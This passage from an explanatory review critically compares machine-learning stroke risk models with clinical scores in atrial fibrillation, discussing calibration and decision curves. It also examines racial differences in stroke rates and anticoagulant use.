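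Stroke rates also depend on where researchers find their patients. Cohorts of hospital inpatients had 2.6 times the stroke rate of cohorts of outpatients (95% interval 1.19 to 5.68). *Refining predictive risk models for stroke in atrial fibrillation*, a review of risk models for New Zealand by Mahawish, White and colleagues, cites average rates of 1.22% a year in prospective studies and 3.8% in retrospective ones. With only nine cohorts, Quinn and colleagues could not separate the effects of study features that occurred together. For example, the European studies had higher rates than the North American ones, but their researchers had also not checked the strokes.

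The choice of stroke rates has large consequences for treatment. *Effect of Variation in Published Stroke Rates on the Net Clinical Benefit* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2018) ran one Markov model on the same 33,434 patients with new AF and changed only the source of the stroke rates. The table shows its warfarin results alongside the yearly stroke rates that NEJM Journal Watch lists for a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 2. Some of the warfarin results come from ACP Internist's *Benefit of anticoagulation for stroke prevention may vary in patients with afib* (2018).

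| Source of stroke rates | Stroke rate at a score of 2 | Best score for starting treatment | QALYs gained by treating scores of 2 or more | Share of those patients who would not benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATRIA (US) | 0.8% | 3 | 6,290 | 60% |
| SPORTIF trials | 2.2% | 1 | 13,230 | 20% |
| Swedish cohort | 2.2% | 2 | 16,710 | 17% |
| Danish registry | 3.7% | 0 | 24,110 | 3% |

With Danish stroke rates, the best policy is to treat everyone with AF. With ATRIA rates, most people at or above the usual cut-off of 2 would gain nothing from warfarin. With DOACs, the best cut-offs were lower but still varied widely. Singer, the senior author, told Kaiser Permanente that most of the variation came from the studies' methods. ATRIA's researchers checked recorded strokes against medical charts, so its rates are more trustworthy than the Danish ones as estimates of ischemic stroke, at least for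 outpatients like those it enrolled.

A learned model's risk estimates depend on the cohort that supplied its labels, so a model trained on labels like the Danish ones would recommend treatment for many more patients than one trained on labels like ATRIA's. Mahawish and colleagues recommend adjusting an existing model to local patients before building a new one, which would correct part of the error. But at a hospital that follows the guidelines, most high-risk patients now take an anticoagulant. If staff recalibrate the model to the strokes they observe there, it will predict patients' risk on the drug and again understate their risk without it.

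## How learned models compare with clinical scores on patient records

Researchers usually compare a learned model with a points score, such as CHA2DS2-VASc, on old patient records. They fit the model to some of the patients, rank the rest by risk with both methods, and check which ranking better matches the strokes that followed. The learned model nearly always does better, but its lead in AUROC ranges from about 0.01, which would hardly change anyone's treatment, to 0.30, which would be a good reason to replace CHA2DS2-VASc. Most of the large leads have little to do with better prediction.

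### The largest reported gain

In a 2026 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, Lin, Chang and Pan predicted stroke within a year of newly diagnosed AF in Taiwan, using only a patient's age, other illnesses and medicines. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.915 in internal testing, and boosted trees had 0.914. In external validation the models scored between 0.877 and 0.886. CHA2DS2-VASc scored much lower, at 0.614 to 0.621.

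The boosted trees and the logistic regression performed almost equally well, which suggests that interactions between features, which a plain logistic regression cannot learn, matter little here. The gain over CHA2DS2-VASc must therefore come from something the two models share: their inputs, the weights fitted to those inputs, or the way the records define a stroke. A hospital could reasonably choose the logistic regression, since its weights fit on a page and a doctor can check them.

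A list of illnesses and medicines alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gain, because CHA2DS2-VASc already uses age and the most important illnesses. Hsu and colleagues, who work at the same university hospital, gave their models 40 features, including blood tests and heart ultrasound measurements, yet their best model had an AUROC of 0.764 and their boosted trees had 0.722.

Timing is one possible explanation. Doctors often discover AF when a patient arrives with a stroke. If follow-up starts at the AF diagnosis and the same stroke then appears in the records as a new event, a model can do very well by recognizing patients who have already had a stroke. It could identify them by their medicines, because doctors start several drugs after a stroke.

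Strokes seem to cluster around the diagnosis in hospital data of this kind. In Hsu and colleagues' cohort, the rate of stroke or TIA fell from 179 per 1,000 person-years in 2014 to 16 in 2019. Most of this fall is more likely due to many patients entering the data in the early years with a stroke and a first AF record close together than to better treatment and prevention, which Hsu and colleagues suggest as a possible reason. Anticoagulants prevent about two thirds of strokes, so even going from treating nobody to treating everybody would have lowered the rate only to about 60.

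External validation does not rule out this shortcut, because the model can use it again at a second hospital that records strokes in the same way. An AUROC near 0.9 is believable as a measure of forecasting only if it stays about that high when strokes from the first days or weeks after the diagnosis are excluded.

Lin and colleagues also found that patients whom the logistic regression labelled high risk responded better to treatment over a longer follow-up. This finding would be valuable if it held in a randomized trial, but in this study doctors had decided whom to treat.

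### Counting people without AF

Lip and colleagues report a similarly high AUROC from the insurance records of 6.46 million Americans who were not taking anticoagulants. Logistic regression reached 0.892, compared with 0.780 for CHA2DS2-VASc. Only 128,047 of these people (2%) had AF. People without AF had 79,526 of the 97,792 strokes, so the AUROC mostly measures how well the model predicts stroke in the general population.

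Predicting stroke is easier in a group that includes people both with and without AF. The people without AF had a mean age of 43, and those with AF had a mean age of 69. Most pairs of one person with a stroke and one without are therefore easy to rank, because one is old and ill and the other is young and healthy. In a population where people over 65 make up a fifth of the total and have four fifths of the strokes, a model that uses only whether someone is over 65 would have an AUROC of 0.80. Among the over-65s its AUROC would be 0.50, because it gives them all the same risk.

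Lip and colleagues tested several intermediate models, which makes it possible to see roughly where their gain came from:

- CHA2DS2-VASc alone: 0.780
- CHA2DS2-VASc plus two yes-or-no items, whether the person has AF and whether they are on a Medicare plan (mostly people over 65): 0.829
- a new points index with more illnesses and new weights, plus the same two items: 0.858
- logistic regression that also uses interactions and two measures of elapsed time: 0.891 in the validation sample

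The two yes-or-no items account for almost half of the gain, but they don't help a doctor whose patient has AF, because the doctor already knows the diagnosis and the patient's age.

The last step is also suspect because one of the two time measures was the length of follow-up, which nobody can know in advance and which the points scores did not use. Including it can improve the ranking simply because people followed for longer have more time to have a stroke.

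The new index gives 19 points for an earlier stroke and 2 for hypertension, a ratio of almost ten to one. The ratio is five to one in GARFIELD-AF and two to one in CHA2DS2-VASc. The new index's weight for an earlier stroke may be so high partly because clinics had coded old strokes again.

Lip and colleagues tested their model on a random third of the same insurance data, although they call this an external validation. The test therefore cannot show that the model works with another insurer's coding or in another country. The simplest method again did best, ahead of boosted trees (AUROC 0.881) and a neural network (0.859).

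### Too few strokes

The precision of an AUROC depends mostly on the number of patients who had a stroke, which may be small even in a large cohort. In *Predicting Stroke in Asian Patients with Atrial Fibrillation Using Machine Learning*, Chen, Gue and colleagues used KERALA-AF, a registry from southern India with 2,101 patients who had a full year of follow-up. Of these, 83 had a stroke. The team kept 30% of the patients for testing, which would leave about 25 strokes. A random forest, which averages many decision trees fitted to random samples of the data, had an AUROC of 0.821, against 0.665 for CHA2DS2-VASc. With 25 strokes, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about ±0.10 for the random forest's AUROC.

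Chen and colleagues then tested their five models on 1,531 patients from APHRS-AF, a registry covering five other Asian countries. The random forest did no better than CHA2DS2-VASc, which had an AUROC of 0.615, and only two of the five models beat the score. The best, a boosted-tree model, reached 0.670, but the team had first retrained it on a fifth of the APHRS-AF patients, so the test was no longer purely external. About 1% of the registry's patients, or roughly 15 people, had a stroke, so the model's lead of 0.055 could easily be due to chance.

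Chen and colleagues conclude that different ethnic groups may need their own models. That is possible, since APHRS-AF included no patients from India. But performance also drops sharply when researchers compare five models using only a few strokes, choose the best one, and test it on new patients. According to Chen and colleagues, a Japanese model for untreated patients, by Nishi and colleagues, held up somewhat better, with its AUROC falling from 0.82 to 0.72 in an external cohort.

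Watanabe, Noyama and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison among random forest, logistic regression, and existing clinical risk scores*, had more patients but still few events. Of 7,406 people in J-RHYTHM, a Japanese registry, 126 had a stroke, TIA or embolism within two years. The random forest had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.62 for CHADS2, 0.61 for CHA2DS2-VASc and 0.59 for logistic regression. The regression did worse than both clinical scores even though it was fitted to these patients and the scores were developed elsewhere. The team started with 42 candidate variables, one for every three events, and with so little data a regression easily fits chance patterns.

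The J-RHYTHM models also could not guide a first prescription, because both used an unstable INR as a predictor, and only patients already taking warfarin have that kind of INR record. In the registry, 86.5% of the patients were taking warfarin.

Chance differences between patient groups can also raise the points score's AUROC. In *Residual risk prediction in anticoagulated patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 15,829 patients in the global GLORIA-AF registry who were already taking an anticoagulant. On the tenth of patients held out for testing, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.712 and CHA2DS2-VA had 0.698, a difference well within chance (P = 0.50). The score's AUROC was only 0.639 on the training patients. The score was not fitted to either group, so the rise of about 0.06, four times the learned model's lead, came from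 the random split.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that machine learning improves prediction. They base this partly on other measures, which depend on the cut-off chosen for high risk. Their target was also broader than stroke. Of the 641 patients with an event, 265 had a heart attack and 243 had an ischemic stroke. One of the most important predictors was whether the patient had stopped taking the anticoagulant, which a doctor would usually learn only after the prediction. Such a model could still help find patients who need closer follow-up on treatment, but it is not meant for deciding whether to start it.

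### What more predictors add

Lu, Hutchens and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of multilabel machine learning models and risk stratification schemas*, avoided several of these problems. They followed 9,670 people with AF for a year after discharge from two hospitals in Perth, Australia. They counted an ischemic stroke only if it was the main reason for a new admission, and they excluded anyone who died or had a stroke or major bleed in the first seven days. Their models could use more than 40 features, including kidney function, hemoglobin and risk of falls. Boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.685, compared with 0.652 for CHA2DS2-VASc. Among the 6,266 patients who went home without an anticoagulant, none of the models did significantly better than CHA2DS2-VASc.

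With only 167 strokes, Lu and colleagues could have missed a modest gain in the untreated group. The result is still discouraging, because doctors most need better predictions for these patients.

Hospital patients are also hard to rank by stroke risk. In Perth their mean age was 77, and 89% had a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 2 or more. When nearly everyone is old and has several risk factors, those factors separate patients poorly and the score's AUROC drops. A fifth of the patients died within the year, more than eleven times as many as had a stroke. Blood tests and signs of frailty predict death well, and the boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.765 for death but predicted stroke much less well.

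The models improved on clinical scores more for bleeding. Boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.709 for major bleeding, while HAS-BLED, at 0.522, was barely better than guessing. Among patients who went home without an anticoagulant, the trees' AUROC was 0.631. Doctors need to know how much bleeding an anticoagulant would add, which they cannot read directly from a prediction of bleeding under current treatment.

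The best evidence for a real gain comes from *Predictors of ischemic stroke and major bleeding among patients with atrial fibrillation*, a 2026 study of 214,749 patients in the United States by Gouda, Harrington and colleagues. They developed their models in Duke University's health system and replicated them in seven others. CHA2DS2-VASc alone had a c-statistic of 0.64–0.69. Adding other routinely recorded clinical variables raised this to 0.74–0.76 for patients not on an anticoagulant at the start, 0.74–0.75 for those on a DOAC and 0.70–0.72 for those on warfarin.

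Gouda and colleagues used regression models that treat death as a competing event. Their gain of very roughly 0.05 to 0.10 came from using more of the information already in the record, such as previous major bleeding and, more contentiously, race, and not from neural networks or boosting. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because the cohort is large and the results were similar across health systems.

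Jung and colleagues found a gain of about the same size with a much more complex model, a neural network trained on 48 features from the Korean national health insurance records of 754,949 people with AF. Yazdi and colleagues give its AUROC as 0.727, against 0.651 for CHA2DS2-VASc. The prediction horizon was five years, so the model is less informative for a decision that a doctor will review in a year.

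A learned model's lead can also look large because the clinical score did unusually badly in that cohort. Yazdi and colleagues cite work by Joddrell and colleagues in which a simple learned model had an AUROC of 0.654 for stroke over three years, against 0.535 for CHA2DS2-VASc. The lead is 0.12, but CHA2DS2-VASc reaches 0.65 in other cohorts. The same doubt applies to the Taiwanese result, because Chen and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.698 for CHA2DS2-VASc in more than 180,000 untreated Asian patients, well above the 0.62 that Lin and colleagues found.

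The table gives each study's best or main learned model. The studies count different events, so comparing the two AUROCs within a row is safer than comparing AUROCs across rows.

| Study | Country | Patients | Horizon | On an anticoagulant | AUROC, learned model | AUROC, CHA2DS2-VASc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Taiwan | – | 1 year | – | 0.915; external 0.877–0.886 | 0.614–0.621 |
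| Lip and colleagues | US | 6,457,412 (2% with AF) | up to 3.5 years | none | 0.892 | 0.780 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Taiwan | 7,710; external 6,822 | 1 year | some | 0.764; external 0.646 | 0.650 |
| Jung and colleagues | South Korea | 754,949 | 5 years | – | 0.727 | 0.651 |
| Gouda and colleagues | US | 214,749 | – | 59% | 0.70–0.76 | 0.64–0.69 |
| Liu and colleagues | nearly 50 countries | 15,829 | up to 3 years | all | 0.712 | 0.698 (CHA2DS2-VA) |
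| Lu and colleagues | Australia | 9,670 | 1 year | 35% | 0.685 | 0.652 |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Japan | 7,406 | 2 years | 86.5% | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Chen and colleagues | India; external: five other Asian countries | 2,101; external 1,531 | 1 year | some | 0.821; external 0.670 | 0.665; external 0.615 |

### Harder tests: ATRIA and GARFIELD-AF

CHA2DS2-VASc is easy to outperform because it was designed for quick use at the bedside and gives the same points to people aged 75 and 95. ATRIA, which has more age bands and a kidney item, is harder to outperform. In Hsu and colleagues' data, ATRIA had an AUROC of 0.703. Their best model's AUROC was 0.114 higher than CHA2DS2-VASc's but only 0.061 higher than ATRIA's, with overlapping confidence intervals. The AUROC of their boosted trees was 0.019 higher than ATRIA's.

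The best model was a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward. Its input was two years of records from before AF first appeared, condensed into 24 monthly entries. Hsu and colleagues gave each feature its own small network and added up the outputs, so one can see how much each feature contributed to a prediction. An earlier stroke or TIA contributed most, followed by kidney function and a blood marker of inflammation.

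They also entered missing test results as −1 instead of filling in an average, so the network could learn from which tests doctors had not ordered. This can help because doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, but ordering habits vary between hospitals. When the team tried the network at a branch hospital in Yunlin, its AUROC fell from 0.764 to 0.646. It is unclear how much of the drop the missing values caused.

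Logistic regression did very badly in this study, with an AUROC of 0.580. The reported version took the whole two-year sequence as input, which meant 960 numbers per patient, with averages replacing missing values. It had only about 400 strokes to learn from. Lin and colleagues' logistic regression used a short list of inputs and performed as well as boosted trees. A flexible model may therefore beat regression only because the regression was badly set up.

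Loring and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2020, building models in one of two large registries, GARFIELD-AF and ORBIT-AF, and testing them in the other. According to Watanabe and colleagues, logistic regression ranked patients at least as well as random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, and it was well calibrated. Its c-statistic for stroke was 0.67 in ORBIT-AF and 0.66 in GARFIELD-AF.

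The GARFIELD-AF score, which is a regression model, beat CHA2DS2-VASc by 0.04 in the comparison that the US guideline cites. Boosted trees beat CHA2DS2-VASc by about the same margin in Perth. A new model that beats CHA2DS2-VASc by 0.04 may therefore do no better than a published regression. To show that machine learning adds something, researchers should compare their model with GARFIELD-AF, ATRIA or a careful regression on the same variables.

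### What the systematic reviews found

*Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Stroke Prognosis and Prediction in Atrial Fibrillation* (Goh and Bhaskar, 2024) pooled 13 studies. Yazdi and colleagues give the learned models' mean AUROC as 0.73 and the total number of participants as 7,094,555. A total that large probably includes the 6.46 million people in Lip and colleagues' study, almost none of whom had AF. The mean fairly summarizes published results, but it is a poor guide to what a given hospital should expect because it mixes different populations, prediction horizons and definitions of stroke.

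Islam and Okere (2026), in *Advancing stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, reviewed eight studies from 2017 to 2024 that developed or tested learned models on health records, and also examined the studies' quality. The studies included 809,523 patients in seven countries. AUROCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.91 for the learned models and from 0.54 to 0.68 for CHA2DS2-VASc. In some comparisons, several models had AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.69, hardly better than the highest for CHA2DS2-VASc.

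Only one of the eight studies included an external validation. Islam and Okere also rated the studies with PROBAST, a checklist for bias in prediction research, and found a high risk of bias in the analysis of seven of the eight (88%). PROBAST's questions on analysis cover faults such as too few events, poor handling of missing data and failure to allow for overfitting, most of which make a model look better than it is. Islam and Okere conclude that the evidence is too weak for doctors to use the models yet.

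Newer studies have dealt with some of these problems. The groups led by Lin, Hsu and Gouda all tested their results on patients from outside the original cohort. But the review's main criticism still applies to much of the field. The AUROC that Hsu and colleagues reported fell by 0.12 at the second hospital, which shows why an AUROC from a single hospital deserves little trust.

### Calibration

Islam and Okere also criticize most of the studies for not accounting for how rare strokes are. A model trained on data in which 98% of patients are stroke-free can appear accurate by classifying everyone as low risk, so researchers often rebalance the data by discarding some stroke-free patients or giving stroke patients more weight. This can help an algorithm learn, but it makes the predicted risks too high unless the researchers correct them afterwards.

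Suppose 2% of patients have a stroke, and a researcher discards stroke-free patients until 20% of those remaining are stroke patients. A model that is well calibrated to the reduced data will give an average patient a risk of about 20%, ten times too high. Multiplying the odds of each predicted risk by the fraction of stroke-free patients that were kept, here about 0.082, corrects this. A predicted risk of 20% then becomes 2%, and 10% becomes 0.9%. The correction does not change the AUROC.

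Hsu and colleagues reduced their training data to four stroke-free patients for each stroke patient, and they describe the network's outputs as uncalibrated. Chen and colleagues gave extra weight to stroke patients and then put their models online. In their worked example, the tool gives a woman over 75 with hypertension, diabetes and kidney disease a value of 0.74, which is above the cut-off of 0.438, so it predicts "stroke". Only 4% of the patients in the registry had a stroke within the year, and her real risk is surely far below 74%. A doctor who read the value as a probability could badly frighten her.

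Lin and colleagues calibrated their boosted trees with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the model's raw output $s$:

$p = \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bs)}}$

$a$ and $b$ are chosen so that the predicted risks match the observed share of strokes as closely as possible. Lin and colleagues report good calibration curves, which plot predicted against observed risk. But if some of the recorded strokes happened before the prediction, the risks would be wrong even though the curve looked just as good.

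Watanabe and colleagues' calibration plots show that both the random forest and the logistic regression overestimated risk among patients with a predicted two-year risk above 3%. The logistic regression also underestimated it among low-risk patients. Overfitting typically makes predictions too extreme at both ends.

### Decision curves

AUROC and calibration do not say whether a model would lead to better decisions. Decision curve analysis is an attempt to measure this. It puts correct and needless treatment on one scale, called net benefit:

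$\text{net benefit} = \dfrac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \dfrac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \dfrac{t}{1-t}$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $t$ is the risk above which one would treat. The last fraction is the harm of a needless treatment relative to the benefit of a correct one, and it follows from the choice of $t$. Someone with a threshold of 1% would accept up to 99 needless treatments to treat one patient correctly, so each needless treatment does 1/99 as much harm as a correct one does good. Researchers calculate net benefit for a range of thresholds and plot it alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one.

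The two invented models from the eight-patient table differ only in calibration, but they have different net benefits at a threshold of 22%. Model 1 flags four patients, two of whom have a stroke, so its net benefit is 2/8 − 2/8 × 0.22/0.78 = 0.18. Model 2 flags only patient A, who has a stroke, so its net benefit is 1/8, or 0.125, about 0.05 lower because of its poor calibration. Treating everyone gives a net benefit of 0.04.

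Lin et al. and Lip et al. both report favorable decision curves. At a threshold of 3.75% in Lip et al., logistic regression had a net benefit of 1.0 per 100 people and the new points index had 0.94. Both did much better than treating everyone, but that is very easy in a population where 98% of people don't have AF. By the study's counts, treating everyone would have a net benefit of about −2.3 per 100. Among the people with AF, 14% of whom had a recorded stroke, treating everyone would have a net benefit of about +10.9 per 100, which a model for AF patients has to beat.

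Treating everyone is hard to beat when the treatment threshold is low and most patients' risk is above it. In a group with an average untreated risk of 3% a year and a threshold of 1%, treating everyone has a net benefit of about 2.0 per 100. If a model correctly identifies a fifth of the group as having a risk of only 0.5%, and their doctors leave them untreated, net benefit rises by 0.1 per 100. For every 1,000 patients, that is equivalent to treating one more person who would otherwise have a stroke.

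The case for a learned model is stronger among patients whose clinical scores do not settle whether to treat them. In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for predicting stroke*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people with a CHA2DS2-VA score of 0 or 1 at a hospital in Xiamen, China. They compared 82 patients who had a stroke with 164 matched patients who did not. This design is an efficient way to look for new risk factors, but one third of the patients in the data had a stroke, whereas the real yearly risk in such patients is around 1%. Before anyone could use such a model to decide on treatment, it would need recalibration in an ordinary cohort of untreated low-score patients. The cohort would have to be large, because 10,000 such patients would have only about 100 strokes in a year.

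## Stroke risk and anticoagulant treatment across racial groups

In the United States, Black people with AF have more strokes than White people with AF, even among patients of similar age with similar illnesses. Black patients are also less likely to take an anticoagulant, which must account for some of the extra strokes. A model trained on US records learns from both differences at once, so its developers need to know roughly how large each is.

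### Stroke rates in US cohorts

The largest comparison used claims from Medicare, the US public insurance program for people aged 65 and over. Among more than 500,000 patients with AF, Black patients had a 66% higher risk of stroke than White patients and Hispanic patients had a 21% higher risk, according to a 2021 review, *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Management of Atrial Fibrillation*. Adjusting for demographics and other illnesses reduced the differences to 46% and 11%. Both groups also had a higher risk of death, but not after adjustment. In ARIC, a study in the same review that followed members of the general population, Black participants with AF had 1.5 to 2 times the White participants' risk of stroke, and similarly higher risks of heart failure and coronary disease.

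In *Sex and racial differences in cardiovascular disease risk*, O’Neal, Alam and colleagues (2019) followed 380,636 insured patients with AF. Black patients had 13.8 strokes per 1,000 person-years, compared with 9.4 among White patients. After adjustment for age, sex, education and the CHA2DS2-VASc items other than sex, the hazard ratio for Black patients relative to White patients was 1.44. The gap was wider among younger patients and did not narrow between 2009 and 2014.

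The true ratio in that population may be higher, because misclassifying patients' race makes the groups' stroke rates look more alike than they are. The database had no recorded race for about 70% of the patients, so commercial software estimated it. In an earlier check, the software correctly identified only 48% of Black people and wrongly labelled 3% of White people as Black. At those rates, in a population that is 10% Black, more than a third of the people labelled Black would be White.

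*Association of Race and Ethnicity With Stroke and Mortality Outcomes* (Essien, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 157,332 patients of the Veterans Health Administration (VA), where patients pay little for care. Black veterans had 55.7 strokes per 1,000 person-years and White veterans had 45.1, although the Black veterans were more than five years younger on average. After adjustment for demographics and illnesses, the hazard ratio for Black compared with White veterans was 1.21 (95% interval 1.15 to 1.26). Further adjustment for anticoagulant use, clinic type, number of visits and neighborhood poverty lowered the ratio to 1.14 (1.09 to 1.20). These added factors together explain about a third of the excess that remained after the first adjustment.

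But the VA stroke rates look too high. White veterans had almost five times as many recorded strokes per year as the White patients in O'Neal and colleagues' study, even though three quarters of the veterans took an anticoagulant and none had a recorded stroke in the two years before their AF diagnosis. O'Neal and colleagues counted only hospital admissions with stroke as the main diagnosis, while the VA codes probably include some old or suspected strokes. If these are equally common in both groups, they pull the hazard ratio towards 1.

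Gouda and colleagues found that race predicted stroke independently of the items in CHA2DS2-VASc. They analyzed patients separately by initial treatment, so differences in initial treatment are unlikely to explain the finding, though differences in later treatment could.

*American Indians and atrial fibrillation* reports, based on California health data, that American Indians have a higher risk of ischemic stroke than other racial groups. Essien and colleagues found no clear difference, but only 804 of their patients were American Indian or Alaska Native, and smaller groups are harder to study.

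### Britain and New Zealand

If the gap came only from how Americans pay for health care, it should disappear in a country where care is free. Frimodt-Møller, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Ethnic Differences in Atrial Fibrillation in the United Kingdom*, using UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 volunteers. Of 10,172 participants with AF, 1,550 had an ischemic stroke, a TIA or a clot elsewhere in the body. Only 37 of those 1,550 were not White.

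Frimodt-Møller and colleagues detected no difference between Black and White participants, but their estimate is too imprecise to show that the risks are equal. The hazard ratio was 1.51, about the same as in the US studies, with an interval from 0.80 to 2.82. The comparison is much more precise among all UK Biobank participants, with or without AF, of whom 6,680 had a stroke. *Does ethnicity influence dementia, stroke and mortality risk?* reports a hazard ratio of 1.53 (1.17 to 2.01) for Black participants after adjustment for genetic risk, lifestyle and other illnesses. So a gap exists in Britain too, and it isn't specific to AF. Some of the extra strokes in Black patients with AF may therefore come from diseased arteries rather than clots in the heart, in which case an anticoagulant would prevent fewer of them.

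| Study | Patients with AF | Black vs White, adjusted | Hispanic vs White, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare claims | over 500,000 | 1.46 | 1.11 |
| O’Neal and colleagues | 380,636 | 1.44 (1.33–1.55) | 1.09 (1.00–1.19) |
| Essien and colleagues | 157,332 | 1.14 (1.09–1.20) | no clear difference |
| Frimodt-Møller and colleagues | 10,172 | 1.51 (0.80–2.82) | – |

In *Refining predictive risk models for stroke in atrial fibrillation*, Mahawish and colleagues pooled the available cohorts to examine whether Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, and Pacific peoples have a higher risk of stroke than New Zealanders of European descent. The odds ratio for stroke was 1.28 for Māori (0.89 to 1.82) and 1.29 for Pacific peoples (P = 0.17), so chance could explain both. For African Americans, who were in more and larger studies, the pooled odds ratio was 1.44 (1.25 to 1.66).

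The New Zealand figures may understate the difference at a given age because the team needed absolute stroke rates and left out studies that reported only age-adjusted ones. A crude comparison between a younger group and an older one can show similar rates even if the younger group has a much higher risk at every age. In unpublished data from Auckland, Māori and Pacific peoples had their strokes at an average age of 61.5, compared with 75.4 for New Zealand Europeans. Almost half of Māori and Pacific patients under 65 with AF are at high risk of stroke, compared with 22% of other patients that age.

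### Who gets an anticoagulant

*Racial differences and geographic variations in oral anticoagulation treatment among Medicare patients* (Jackson, Kang and colleagues, 2024) examined the claims of 2,390,830 people with AF and a CHA2DS2-VASc score of at least 2. Within a year of the first AF claim in the study period, 56.1% of Black patients and 47.4% of White patients had filled no prescription for an anticoagulant (unadjusted percentages). Adjusting for stroke risk would probably widen the gap, since Black patients had a mean CHA2DS2-VASc score of 5.3 and White patients 4.5, although Black patients also had higher bleeding scores.

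Black patients went untreated most often in the southeastern states, where stroke is also most common. Most counties showed no statistically significant difference, but this is weak evidence that no difference existed, because the study averaged only about 45 Black patients per county (140,502 patients across 3,143 US counties). The significant differences were mostly in populous places such as Los Angeles, New York City and Miami, which had enough patients to detect them.

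More recent data come from *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in Anticoagulation for Atrial Fibrillation by Sex* (Tate, White and colleagues, 2025), a snapshot of 108,999 patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group based in Boston, in October 2022. Of the White patients, 62.5% had an active anticoagulant prescription, compared with 56.1% of the Black patients. Relative to White patients, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.84 for Black patients (0.77 to 0.91), 0.92 for Hispanic patients (0.85 to 0.99) and 0.80 for Asian patients (0.72 to 0.88).

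| Group | Men treated | Odds ratio vs White men | Women treated | Odds ratio vs White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 61.8% | 1 | 63.4% | 1 |
| Black | 55.0% | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) | 57.4% | 0.82 (0.73–0.93) |
| Hispanic | 54.4% | 0.87 (0.79–0.97) | 59.3% | 0.99 (0.89–1.11) |
| Asian | 53.9% | 0.71 (0.63–0.81) | 60.1% | 0.93 (0.80–1.09) |

Tate and colleagues describe a "double hit" for Black women, because women had lower adjusted odds of treatment than men (odds ratio 0.66) and Black women had lower odds than White women. Before adjustment, however, women were slightly more likely than men to be on an anticoagulant, among both Black and White patients. The lower odds for women appear only after adjustment for age and for CHA2DS2-VASc, which gives women an extra point, so their interpretation depends on whether that point reflects a real difference in risk. The racial gap in treatment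 is about the same size in both sexes.

Racial differences in treatment also vary with stroke risk. Among patients with a score of 2 or more, 67.2% of White patients and 62.2% of Black patients took an anticoagulant, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.89 (0.82 to 0.98). At scores of 0 or 1, the shares were 33.9% and 25.1%, but the Black patients in this group were about nine years younger, and adjustment removed nearly all of the difference (0.93, 0.74 to 1.17). Undertreatment of Black patients is therefore clearest among those who need the drug most. For Asian patients, there was a clear gap at low scores (0.64) and none at high scores.

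Racial groups also differ in which anticoagulant they receive. Reynolds, Khosrow-Khavar and Dave (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Initiation of Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, analyzed 950,698 cases in which a Medicare patient started an anticoagulant between 2010 and 2019. Because every patient in the study was treated, it measures the choice between a direct oral anticoagulant (DOAC) and warfarin. The adjusted odds of starting a DOAC were 23% lower for Black patients and 13% lower for Hispanic patients than for White patients.

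The 23% figure refers to odds and sounds larger than the difference in practice. Over the decade, DOACs accounted for 66% of anticoagulant starts among Black patients and 72% among White patients. The gap was larger early on. In 2011, 64.5% of Black patients started on warfarin, compared with 49.5% of White patients. By 2019 the gap had closed, with 7.5% of Black patients and 9.6% of White patients starting on warfarin.

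In the Boston data from 2022, Black patients on an anticoagulant were still somewhat less likely to have a DOAC (odds ratio 0.83, 0.73 to 0.94). Both results can be right because Reynolds and colleagues counted new starts, while the Boston data include people who started warfarin years earlier and stayed on it. *Pharmacoequity in Anticoagulation Among Medicare Patients With Venous Thromboembolism* used newer data and also found no Black–White gap in DOAC starts from 2019 to 2022, though its patients were taking the drugs for venous clots. These findings on new starts cover only patients who began treatment, so they don't show whether equal shares of each group do so.

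Patients on the same drug may also get unequal protection from it. *Differences in quality of anticoagulation care delivery according to ethnoracial group* (Vazquez, Yates and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 96 US studies. White patients with AF were more likely to get an anticoagulant in 25 of 34 studies, and White patients on warfarin had better INR control in all 12 studies that compared it. These counts give small, weak studies the same weight as large ones, and the reviewers did not rate study quality, but the INR finding is hard to dismiss because it held in all 12 studies. A record that shows only that a patient is on warfarin, without their INR control, will overstate how well the drug protects Black patients.

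### What could explain the gaps

Lack of insurance cannot explain the Medicare or VA results, because everyone in those studies had coverage. Cost could still matter in Medicare, where patients pay part of their drug costs. It matters much less in the VA, but an earlier VA study that Jackson and colleagues cite still found that Black patients had lower adjusted odds of starting any anticoagulant (odds ratio 0.90, 0.85 to 0.95).

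Poor access to doctors is also an incomplete explanation, at least for veterans. In Essien and colleagues' cohort, 58.5% of Black patients saw a cardiologist within 90 days of their AF diagnosis, compared with 47.4% of White patients, and a larger share of Black patients had regular primary care visits. Where people live seems to matter more for access to new drugs. Reynolds and colleagues ranked counties by a social vulnerability index covering poverty, housing and transport. The Black–White gap in DOAC starts had largely closed by 2013 in the least vulnerable quarter of counties, but only by 2018 in the most vulnerable.

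None of these studies can separate what doctors offer from what patients want. Medicare claims show whether a patient filled a prescription. If she did not, her doctor may never have suggested the drug, or she may have declined it or found it too expensive. Tate and colleagues counted active prescriptions, whether or not patients filled them, but this still cannot distinguish patients who refused the drug from those whose doctors did not offer it. They suggest that prescriber bias may contribute to racial differences in treatment. That is plausible, but testing it would require notes of what doctors and patients discussed, or an experiment that changes how doctors prescribe.

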